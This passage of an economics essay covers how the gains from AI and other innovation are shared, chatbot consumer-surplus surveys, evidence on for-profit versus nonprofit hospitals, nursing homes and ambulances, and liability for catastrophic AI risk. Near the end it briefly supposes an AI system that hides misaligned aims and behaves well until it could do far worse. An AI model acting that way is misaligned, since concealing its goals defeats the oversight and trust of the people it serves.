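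Economists were still debating the general question in May 2026. Philippe Aghion and two co-authors argued that America's lead in technology had raised American wages and profits and widened the gap with Europe. Paul Krugman replied that falling prices had spread the gains to users everywhere. DeLong (2026), in *Paul Krugman, Cui Bono from the Coming of the Bio-Info Tech-Attention Economy*, agreed with Krugman and repeated his comparison with the Netherlands. American and Dutch workers now produce about the same amount per hour, although measured productivity has grown much faster in America. If faster growth translated fully into higher living standards, the Dutch would have been about 25% better off than Americans a generation ago, but they were not. DeLong accepts that profits, which did go to the producers, are "a different story".

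### Returns to research

Another approach is to compare what research costs with what everyone gains from it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the whole country stops innovating for a year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. Every later advance arrives a year late, so people are poorer in each future year by one year's growth. In return, society has put off a year's research spending. The benefit per dollar of research is therefore:

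(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

In this formula, g is the growth in income per person that comes from innovation (1.8%), r is the discount rate (5%), and x/y is research spending as a share of national income (2.7%). With these American figures, each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits.

The estimated return on a dollar of research depends heavily on the assumptions. A discount rate of 10% halves it to $6.70. If research takes twenty years to pay off, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useless without new machines and buildings, and all of that investment is counted as a cost, it falls to $4.00. Including better health and benefits to other countries raises it to more than $20, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026). Even $4 is a very good return, but it is an average over all research, public and private, including the failures,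 and an additional dollar could easily return less.

When an AI laboratory finds a better way to train models, other firms learn from the discovery, which economists call a knowledge spillover. The laboratory also takes customers from its competitors, which is called business stealing. This adds to the laboratory's profit, but the part that comes only from moving customers from one seller to another adds nothing to the total value produced. If business stealing were the larger effect, companies might well be spending too much on research.

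*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated two effects of a firm's research on other firms. Research should help firms working on similar technology, through spillovers, and hurt firms competing for the same customers. The effects can be measured separately because some firms hold patents in the same fields but sell to different customers, while others compete for customers using different technology. To check that research was the cause, the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. It found both effects, but the spillovers were much larger, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) added data up to 2015 and estimated the return on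 extra research at 58% for society and 14% for the firm.

On those figures, the firm gets about a quarter of the return, far more than 2.2%, probably mainly because the 14% includes the normal return that Nordhaus subtracted. Innovation Growth Lab describes a patent study with a result similar to Lucking's. It looked at small firms with grants from the US Department of Energy and found that each patent by a grant recipient led to three more by other inventors. It estimated that innovators capture 25% to 50% of the technological value they generate. Patents measure inventions, though, and leave out most of what customers gain.

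These findings support the premise that growth and discovery spread the benefits of innovation, but they are weaker support for leaving research to profit-seeking companies. Economists in this field usually conclude that governments should pay for more research because companies neglect benefits they cannot sell. Innovation Growth Lab cites a gross social return of 140% to 210% on government research outside defence. Spillovers also depend on other people finding out what a company has learned, so a laboratory that keeps its methods secret produces fewer of them. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to encourage publication and share their patents.

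### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much they value them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people instead. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. The companies' American revenue from it was about $7 billion.

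They asked each person in the survey whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a certain sum, which varied at random. A subscriber who quits also saves the subscription fee, so the answer already takes the price into account. Figures that Collis showed in a talk give the share of users who would have taken the money at each price:

| Offer for a month without AI tools | Users who would accept |
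|---|---|
| $1 | 44% |
| $3 | 49% |
| $7 | 54% |
| $20 | 58% |
| $55 | 72% |
| $150 | 73% |
| $400 | 88% |

Half of users would have taken about $3. The average is much higher, at $98, because more than a quarter of users refused $150 and about an eighth refused $400. Multiplying $98 by 82.3 million users and twelve months gives the $97 billion.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in March 2026 with about 1,900 people, in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. The average had risen to $124.50, the median to about $11, and the yearly total to $172 billion. The latest update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% in a year. The number of users was still growing, but the value to each user had fallen slightly since March.

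If every user had been like the median one, the March total would have been about $16 billion. The other $156 billion comes from people who say they would need a lot of money to quit. Nobody in the survey actually had to quit, and the researchers acknowledge that people may answer differently when nothing is at stake. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Other choices make the estimate too low. The researchers capped every answer at $500, although 12% of users refused that amount, and going without AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month.

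These numbers would be hard to explain away completely, and they support the claim that the products are worth more to users than they cost.

The split between users and companies is less certain. Collis put the users' share of the gains at about 93% in 2024, but this counts all of the companies' revenue as gain, even though serving users costs a great deal. Anthropic was still making an operating loss in 2026. Investors are in effect paying for part of what users enjoy, and they expect to get the money back, possibly through higher prices.

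The survey also leaves out gains that reach people through their work or other people's discoveries, and forecasts of those gains vary widely. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes a deliberately conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of about $30 trillion, even that would be worth up to $200 billion a year. His estimate depends on how many tasks AI can do, and that number has grown since he published it.

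### Products that users wish did not exist

Brynjolfsson asked about one person quitting while everyone else carries on, which gives a misleading answer for some products. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how the students would feel if all the participants at their university left together. The researchers said they would carry out some of these choices for real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

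| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To quit after other students had also received an offer to quit | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to quit, themselves included | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 to each user. But much of that was the cost of being left out:

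value of having the product when others have it = value of the product existing + cost of being left out

Students needed an average of $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $24 to have everyone leave, themselves included, a difference of $79. They gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. People who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average, to get other students off it. In the same experiment with map apps, users wanted everyone to keep them, so a general dislike of technology companies can't explain the result.

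The students were not typical of all users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused to join the Instagram study were less likely to want a world without Instagram, though 39% of them still did. The mass departure never took place because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university.

A company can exploit this kind of trap. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from other brands of phone in green bubbles. Teenagers may buy an iPhone to avoid the stigma of green bubbles, and a survey would count their relief as consumer surplus.

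AI chatbots could resemble either TikTok or maps, depending on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash benefits whether or not the neighbours have one. A job applicant who uses one to polish a cover letter may only be keeping up with other applicants, and all of them might prefer that nobody did it. Nearly half of the users in the 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than other users did. Their answers don't show how much of that value comes from better work and how much from fear of falling behind colleagues. A version of the TikTok experiment with chatbots would help separate the two.

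### People who lose

A survey of users leaves out people who are harmed by a product but don't use it. In an extreme historical example, DeLong argues that the main economic beneficiaries of cotton slavery in the American South were the people who bought cheap cloth, because competition passed most of the gains on to them. A survey of those buyers would have measured an enormous consumer surplus but not the harm to the enslaved people who grew the cotton.

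Surveys of AI's value to its users leave out the losses of workers it replaces. Suppose a firm pays a translator $100 for a job she would have done for $70, then switches to an AI service that does it for $20. The firm gains $80 and the translator loses $30. Society still gains $50 plus whatever the AI company earns, but a survey of users would count only the $80. The translator loses more if she spends months looking for other work. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is reducing employment among young people, so nobody can yet say how much to subtract from users' gains.

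Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis. They leave out companies' profits, addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, changes in the pace of scientific discovery, and the risk of rare disasters. Until a catastrophe happens, a model with a small chance of helping someone cause one is worth as much to its users as a model without that risk.

### What would have happened anyway

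How much credit any one company deserves for AI's benefits depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even a complete account of AI's benefits would not show this difference.

Suppose a company releases a product that brings the public $10 billion of value a year for ten years. If nobody else could have made it, the company has contributed $100 billion. If a rival would have released the same product six months later, the company has contributed $5 billion. If the rival's version would also have been 10% worse for the remaining nine and a half years, that adds $9.5 billion. The company's contribution is then $14.5 billion, the value of having the product earlier and at higher quality. Users asked how much value they got from the product would still report the full $100 billion.

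Chatbots seem to be close substitutes. People in the 2026 survey used 2.6 of them on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $172 billion is what Americans would lose if all these tools vanished. If only one did, most of its users would probably switch within a day and lose much less. But each company also adds value by pushing its rivals to improve their models and keep prices down, and some of today's quality and low prices may exist only because several companies are competing.

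A company with low appropriability can still capture a large share of its counterfactual impact. In the earlier example, the innovator's $26 was 1.8% of $1,430, but that total assumed that no one else would ever have come up with the innovation. If someone else would have done so a year later, the innovator added only about $100, and $26 is about a quarter of that. A company can even earn more than it contributes. Suppose it launches a chatbot just like the existing ones and persuades ten million people to switch at $20 a month. It would take in $2.4 billion a year while the public gained almost nothing.

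AI developers often defend themselves by arguing that if they did not build powerful systems, someone less careful would. This argument has some merit, but it applies to benefits as well as risks. If a rival would have built the same model anyway, the company can't take full credit for the diseases the model helps cure while calling its dangers inevitable. It can fairly claim credit for what it does differently from that rival, such as testing a model for longer, publishing safety research or charging less. Several of these measures cost money, so investors have the most reason to object to them.

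## Do for-profit providers serve people worse than nonprofit ones?

Health care is a good place to check whether investors' financial claims on a company affect how it treats people, because for-profit, nonprofit and public providers often do the same work in the same city, and researchers can compare how many of their patients die. Economists also have a theory of why the results might differ when buyers cannot judge the quality of a service.

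### Why nonprofits exist

Buyers and donors sometimes cannot tell what they got for their money. Someone who pays a charity to feed children abroad, for example, never meets the children. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure. It allows a seller who keeps the profits to deliver less than he promised. The managers of a nonprofit have less reason to cheat, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from pocketing what they save. People can therefore sensibly prefer a nonprofit even if its managers are no kinder than anyone else. A 2025 article in the Columbia Law Review, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, still calls contract failure the leading economic theory of nonprofits.

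In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a simple model. A founder picks a legal form, sells her service at an agreed price, and then decides how good to make it. No court can check the quality. If she runs a nonprofit, she can take any surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office or longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash.

Suppose an entrepreneur opens a nursery. Good care costs $600 a month per child, but once the parents have paid, she could save $100 of that by hiring less able staff. She would pay $70 to avoid doing so, because of her conscience and her reputation. If the nursery is for-profit, she hires the less able staff anyway, because the $100 she gains in cash is more than $70. If it is a nonprofit, she can spend the $100 only on perks that she values at $50, so she keeps the better staff.

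Parents can work this out too. Suppose they will pay $700 for a nursery they expect to be careful and $610 for one they expect to cut corners. The nonprofit has $100 left over, which is worth $50 to the founder, while the for-profit has $110 left over, which is worth $40 to her after she subtracts the $70. So even a mostly selfish founder does better by giving up her right to the profits.

A for-profit founder improves quality until c′(q) = b, and a nonprofit founder until d × c′(q) = b. Here c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality, b is the harm to her conscience or reputation from a little less quality, and d is what a dollar of perquisites is worth to her. Since d is less than 1 and each further improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit has higher quality.

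In the model, founders also tend to avoid the nonprofit form as potential profits grow, whether or not customers still need the protection it offers. If parents become willing to pay $100 more for either kind of nursery, the nonprofit is worth $100 to the founder and the for-profit $140. She now chooses the for-profit, and the children get worse care. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits.

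The promise is also worthless if a founder can charge the higher price as a nonprofit, then convert to a for-profit and take the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the promise fairly credible by restricting how converted firms use the money, though they acknowledged some abuses.

Tax breaks do not seem to be the main reason nonprofits exist. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was founded in 1892, before the country had a permanent income tax. Volunteers supply nearly 40% of the labour in American nonprofits, and they cannot deduct the value of their time from their taxes.

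Other economists have found weaknesses in the theory. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, pointed out that nonprofit boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and he expected many nonprofits to end up serving their own staff, rather like workers' cooperatives, unless competition stopped them. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended models like the nursery one to repeated sales. He found that the for-profit form is preferable where a firm can sustain a reputation, because the owner would lose future customers by treating current ones badly.

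A recent law article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It rejects the usual comparison of how much nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. This objection has some merit, because a nonprofit manager gains less from cutting quality but may also lose less when customers leave. Laziness can also lead her to neglect customers as easily as greed can.

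### What a contract leaves out

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether to run a prison or school themselves or pay a company to do it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows why a company may cut costs too far even if it keeps to its contract.

A contract can set the number of beds in a prison, but nobody can foresee every situation guards will face. In the model, a manager can work on two kinds of ideas that the contract does not cover. One kind saves money but lowers quality, such as hiring less experienced guards. The other raises quality but costs money, such as a better way to prevent fights. Whoever controls the building decides whether to carry out either kind.

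A private contractor controls the building, so he can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving, while the prisoners and the public bear the loss of quality. If he thinks of an improvement, however, he has to persuade the government to pay for it, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so he has to take account of the harm a cost cut would do. He gets at most half of the net gain from either change, and less if the government can replace him and keep his idea.

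Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, c′(e) the extra saving from a little more effort and b′(e) the extra harm to quality. Effort stops at different points:

- Best for society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1
- Private contractor: c′(e) = 1
- Public employee: (λ/2) × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

The 1 on the right is the cost of the effort itself. λ is 1 if the government cannot do without this employee and lower if it can. The contractor's equation has no term for harm.

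For an example, let the saving be 24√e and the harm be e, both in thousands of dollars, and let λ be 1.

| | Effort | Saving | Harm to quality | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 36 | 144 | 36 | 72 |
| Private contractor | 144 | 288 | 144 | 0 |
| Public employee | 16 | 96 | 16 | 64 |

The contractor saves three times as much as the employee, so anyone looking only at the budget would hire him. But his last cuts do the most harm, and they cancel everything society gained from the earlier ones.

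Different numbers could reverse the ranking. If cost cuts did little harm, the contractor's eagerness to make them would be a benefit. He also has a stronger incentive than a replaceable employee to think of improvements. Hart and colleagues concluded that private provision is always cheaper in their model, but its quality can be higher or lower. They also found that the problem disappears if people can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, because cutting quality then lowers the price a supplier can charge.

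The comparison is between companies and governments. Like public employees, the people who run nonprofits cannot keep all the money they save by cutting costs.

### Could a charity be for-profit?

Malani and Posner (2007), in *The Case for For-Profit Charities*, doubted that the nonprofit form deserves its privileges. They imagined an entrepreneur who raises $10 million to develop water filters for poor countries, does it for $8 million and keeps the rest. The prospect of earning that $2 million might make her efficient or persuade her to turn down a better-paid job. Yet American donors can deduct gifts to a nonprofit from their taxable income, but not gifts to her. A donor who pays tax at 33% therefore needs about $150 of pre-tax income to give her $100, compared with $100 to give a nonprofit the same amount.

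Malani and Posner argued that tax breaks should depend on what an organisation does, whatever its legal form. They accepted that the non-distribution constraint may reassure donors, but only imperfectly. Selfish people can run nonprofits too, since the tax breaks make a comfortable salary more secure. They also argued that a contract could offer the same reassurance, because courts can verify profits even though they cannot easily verify quality. A for-profit charity could promise donors that a manager with a fixed wage and no shares would control it, and hire an auditor to check, or it could refund any profit to donors at the end of the year.

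These contracts support much of Hansmann's argument, because they work by keeping the profits away from the person who decides on quality. The water-filter entrepreneur has made no such promise, and her donors cannot tell whether she saved the $2 million by inventing a better process or by making worse filters. A published reply, *Decoupling?*, also objected that Malani and Posner had not made a positive case for so broad a reform. Still, Malani and Posner were right that a legal form is only one way to restrain people who would profit from cutting quality, and that other arrangements might work equally well.

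### Hospitals and dialysis centres

The best-known evidence on hospitals comes from P.J. Devereaux and colleagues, who pooled 14 American studies of adult patients in 2002. *Does Ownership Matter?*, a later overview of research on health care providers, reports that they found a 2% higher risk of death at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 3.8%, after adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, 102 would die at for-profit ones. One study of births, covering 1.6 million patients, found a larger difference of 9.5%. Devereaux's team also found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit dialysis centres and 19% higher payments for care at for-profit hospitals, although the studies of payments disagreed widely.

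The gap is bigger in more recent data. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten American states, using 1.17 million admissions of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. At the for-profit hospitals, 9.9% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 8.8% at the nonprofits. After adjustment for patients' health and the type of hospital, the gap was 0.48 percentage points for surgical patients and 1.13 points for patients with conditions such as pneumonia or heart failure.

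McHugh and colleagues also surveyed more than 17,000 nurses. At the for-profit hospitals, 71% said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at the nonprofits. Differences in staffing could statistically account for 40% to 45% of the gap in deaths. The for-profit hospitals weren't short of money. Their operating margin averaged 6.9%, while the nonprofits' averaged −1.8%. This fits the theory, since patients can hardly judge before an operation whether a ward has enough nurses.

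But the study covers a single year and cannot establish that ownership caused the deaths. Companies choose where to buy or build hospitals, and doctors and patients choose where to go. The for-profit hospitals in the study were less likely to be rural or to do much teaching. McHugh and colleagues adjusted for those differences, but others may remain.

Research on dialysis shows how much adjustment can matter. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* covers about 400,000 patients. Those at nonprofit centres initially seemed to go into hospital 5% less often, but the gap vanished after the researchers also accounted for region, how long the current owner had held the centre, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis. The specialist visits happened before the centre could affect anyone's health. However, the final comparison left out almost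 a third of patients because their records were incomplete, and excluding them might also have changed the result. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates at both kinds of centre between 1998 and 2003.

The comparison can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that a slightly smaller share of American heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%) than at nonprofit ones (6.53%), but more of the for-profit patients had to return within 30 days. A count of deaths in hospital also misses people who die soon after they leave. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes a similar problem in Illinois, where for-profit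 nursing homes seemed to have 3% lower mortality than others. The researchers had counted only deaths inside the homes, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

Another way to deal with selection is to follow hospitals that change from one form to the other, comparing each hospital with itself, in the same town and often with the same staff. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found in 2002 that mortality rose in the first year or two after hospitals became for-profit, while profits rose and staffing fell. Most of the decline in quality then faded. In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit with 631 similar ones that had not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and the researchers detected no difference in mortality between the two groups.

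Studies of conversion have their own bias. Nonprofit hospitals often convert because they need money, and the buyer's spending on repairs and new equipment may offset the harm from cuts elsewhere. A nonprofit that is willing to sell may also have already been behaving like a business. Even so, these studies make it hard to attribute the whole gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals to their legal form. The evidence is consistent with for-profit ownership doing a small amount of harm on average, in some settings but not others.

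### Private equity in nursing homes

Private equity firms pool investors' money, borrow more, and buy companies, usually hoping to sell them at a profit within several years. This gives them a stronger and more urgent interest in raising profits than most owners have. About 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit, so researchers can compare private equity with other for-profit owners.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, using data on about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The sample included 4.2 million Medicare patients who came for short stays, typically to recover after a hospital procedure. The main outcome measured was whether a patient died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

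When the researchers compared homes before and after a purchase, allowing for changes at other homes, mortality rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the new owners were also admitting healthier patients, which should have made mortality fall. To correct for this, the researchers compared people by how close they lived to a home owned by a private equity firm. Most people go to a home nearby, typically within five miles, and whether the closest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are, so the comparison works somewhat like a lottery. By this measure, mortality rose by 11%, or between one and two more deaths for every 100 patients.

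Several other changes make this result believable. Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, moving and feeding, spent 3% less time per patient. The homes increased their use of registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were mainly among patients at lower risk. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. Their reported profits did not rise, but they paid more in rent and in fees to their owners, so the investors could still earn good returns.

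Gupta and colleagues warn that private equity firms tended to buy larger, urban nursing homes, so the effect might be different in other homes. Some patients did slightly better. A smaller study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of declining quality, though it did not look at deaths. Other researchers found that nurse staffing rose after private equity purchases where homes faced strong competition and fell where they did not. Private equity-owned homes did as well as other homes or better during the COVID-19 pandemic.

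The 11% measures what happened when owners with an unusually strong interest in profit took over homes from other for-profit owners. Because every home in the study was for-profit, it doesn't estimate the harm from profit-seeking in general. Most of the homes' revenue came from the government, and frail patients could rarely shop around, so homes faced little market pressure to maintain the quality of care.

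### Ambulances in Stockholm

The most convincing test of the theory about contracts comes from Stockholm County, Sweden, where private companies and a public provider both run ambulances. A dispatcher normally sends the nearest available ambulance, regardless of who owns it, so patients and crews cannot choose each other.

Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied ambulance calls between 2009 and 2016. They compared patients who had called from the same block, about 190 metres by 140, because people who live near a private ambulance station might differ from those who live near a public one. Within a block, whether a private or public ambulance came depended mostly on where the vehicles happened to be.

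The private crews cost less, responded to calls 8% more quickly and reached patients 7% more quickly. The county monitored these times closely and could fine a company whose crews were slow to set off, but it did not impose fines for bad health outcomes.

Patients were more likely to die if a private ambulance crew attended them. About 31% of patients in the study died within three years, many of them old or already very ill. Being sent a private ambulance raised that risk by 0.42 percentage points, a relative increase of 1.4%. Knutsson and Tyrefors calculated that this meant about 420 more deaths for each year of calls. By a conservative estimate, the loss of healthy life was worth a quarter of the cost of the service, considerably more than the county saved by hiring private companies.

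The difference seems to have come from the crews' judgment. Public crews left 10% of patients at home, and private crews left about 13%. Private crews also identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease, although their patients were just as ill. They did no worse with cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. The companies paid for fewer skills. Their staff worked longer hours, got less training on the job, changed employers more often and were more often temporary. The companies had no financial reason to leave people at home, since they received a fixed sum whatever the crews decided.

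This closely matches what Hart and colleagues predicted. The companies did well on what the county measured while saving money in areas it didn't track. The harm could have happened without anyone intending it, because a company could adopt each of these staffing policies without knowing that it would lead to deaths.

Knutsson and Tyrefors compared companies with a public provider, and no nonprofits were competing for the contracts. Private ownership also did not have the same effect in every Swedish service. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues studied elderly care between 1990 and 2009 in *Privatization and quality* (2016). According to Knutsson and Tyrefors, they found lower mortality in private nursing homes. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that choice could explain the difference, because families can avoid a bad nursing home but people having a stroke don't compare ambulances. A better contract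 might also help. In a project called *Procure Better*, Knutsson and Tyrefors are now studying whether stricter requirements improved the private ambulances.

### Companies owned by foundations

Some large companies that pay dividends are controlled by nonprofits. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up in 1876, now holds roughly three-quarters of the votes in Carlsberg with less than a third of the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with a minority of the shares. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes, and a separate trust holds most of the voting rights. The foundations spend their dividends on causes such as science, health and education.

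A 2004 study by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed about as well as other companies listed there. Economists might have expected them to do badly, because a foundation's directors gain little personally if the company prospers, and no outsider can buy control and replace them. Later work by Thomsen and three co-authors found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

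Hansmann, who developed the contract-failure theory, and Thomsen also compared foundation-owned companies with one another. The companies tended to do better when their foundation kept some distance, for example by having different people on its board than on the company's. One explanation is that directors who do not run the business find it easier to judge its managers by results.

Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has become successful, and many foundations are not allowed to sell it. These companies would therefore probably last a long time even if foundations were mediocre owners. The findings still show that a company can compete for decades without shareholders in control, which is evidence against the worry that limits on investors must ruin a business.

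They provide much less evidence about whether such companies treat the public better, because shareholders also want companies to survive and make a profit. Novo Nordisk, like its main competitors, raised its American list prices for insulin for years, and it announced cuts of up to 75% only in 2023. In 2025, when the company was losing ground in weight-loss drugs, its chair and six other directors left after a dispute with the foundation over the board, and the foundation's own chair took over. The foundation clearly had power over the company, but it was using that power to make the company more competitive.

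### What carries over to AI developers

Users can judge much of an AI model's quality for themselves. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet soon finds out whether it works, and can switch to another model if it doesn't. Reputation and competition probably protect people here about as well as they do with other software. But users cannot see how thoroughly a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, how well it protects the model from theft, or which staff warnings it ignored. Savings in these areas are hard to notice and could go unpunished for years, much like a shortage of trained ambulance staff.

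The Stockholm results also suggest a risk in basing safety rules on a few measurements. If a government or a large customer requires good scores on certain tests, a developer has a strong incentive to do well on them but less reason to look for dangers that the tests miss. A good score could also make everyone else less likely to look for those dangers.

The theory of contract failure fits AI less well when the people harmed are neither customers nor donors, because Hansmann was concerned with buyers and donors who get less than they pay for. A nonprofit developer might serve its users faithfully and still take risks with everybody else, especially if its staff wanted to be first to build something important. It would have no owners seeking profit, but ambition and prestige could still lead it to take such risks.

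Health care researchers could compare hundreds of hospitals and millions of patients, but nobody can estimate the effect of ownership on AI safety in the same way. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and there is no matching group of nonprofits. These companies also release new models every few months, so a three-year follow-up like the one in Stockholm would describe models that their developers had long since replaced.

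Frontier AI companies also differ from hospitals and foundation-owned companies in their need for capital. Hospitals can fund themselves through fees, gifts and loans, and most foundation-owned companies were already profitable when their foundations took over. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and none of this evidence shows how one could pay for the computing power that frontier AI needs.

Employees and outside investors own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the people who decide how long to test a model can become richer by releasing it sooner, whether or not a body such as the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors above them. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit is trustworthy because the person who chooses the quality cannot keep the money saved by lowering it. Both companies lack that protection and have to rely on directors who are willing to overrule people with a great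 deal of money at stake.

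## Why might the argument fail for advanced AI?

If a nursing home neglects a patient, a court can usually make it pay for the harm, but an AI developer could one day do more damage than its assets could cover. Developers are also racing one another, the growth they promise may come with a risk to everyone's survival, and their owners could keep a much larger share of the gains than innovators have kept in the past.

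### Harm larger than the company

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay the damages they owe. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this changes their behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one, because he would lose everything either way. Limited liability puts a company's shareholders in the same position, because they can lose no more than they invested.

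Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model before it has finished the tests. The early release adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage, a bit less than half of what the world produces in a year.

| | Gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $20 billion | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Society | $20 billion | 1% of $50 trillion = $500 billion | −$480 billion |

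The company goes ahead. Even if its users gained six times as much as the company did, society would still lose about $360 billion on average.

On these figures, the company would accept any risk below 2%, while society should refuse any risk above 0.04%. The first threshold is fifty times the second because the damage is fifty times what the company is worth.

Shavell's model has the same gap in spending on safety. Let x be the cost of precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident once they are in place, L the damage and y the injurer's assets. Then:

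- Society is best off with the lowest x + p(x)L
- An injurer who cares only about money chooses the lowest x + p(x)y

So the company in the example would pay up to $10 billion to remove the risk, although removing it is worth $500 billion. In the model, injurers with more assets take more care, which is a small point in favour of commercial success. Anthropic has more to lose from a disaster than a start-up with an equally dangerous AI model, or than a large developer close to bankruptcy.

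The company's directors and staff would suffer in the disaster too, and most of them presumably care about other people. But these are reasons for them to act against the owners' financial interest, which ordinary corporate governance enforces.

### Insurance and damages

Governments could require developers to carry insurance. If the company had to buy cover for the full $50 trillion, a fair premium for the early release would be $500 billion, so it would finish its tests instead. It would not buy this cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on cover for losses he would never have to pay.

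No insurer could pay $50 trillion either, so insurance raises the cap without removing it. Insurance can also make firms less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe precautions and to weaken them when they cannot. His earlier paper gives the example of a nuclear plant that has less reason to train its operators once it is insured, because the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. An AI developer's insurer would have the same difficulty judging the developer's testing and security.

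Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has a broader plan. It combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026).

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a $6 billion precaution would halve the 1% risk in the example. Under strict liability, the company wouldn't take it, because it would save only $5 billion in expected losses. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the precaution as adequate care, taking it frees the company from liability and saves $10 billion in expected losses,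 so the company would take it. But a negligence rule, unlike strict liability, works only if a court can decide what adequate care would have been, and frontier AI has no settled standard.

The most original part of Weil's plan is its use of punitive damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. Weil would therefore make a company pay for that risk earlier, when it causes a smaller harm that shows it was running the larger risk. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* describes an AI system that reveals in a limited accident that it does not share its users' aims. A more calculating system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse. Punitive damages would charge the company for that risk, since ordinary damages would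 cover only the accident.

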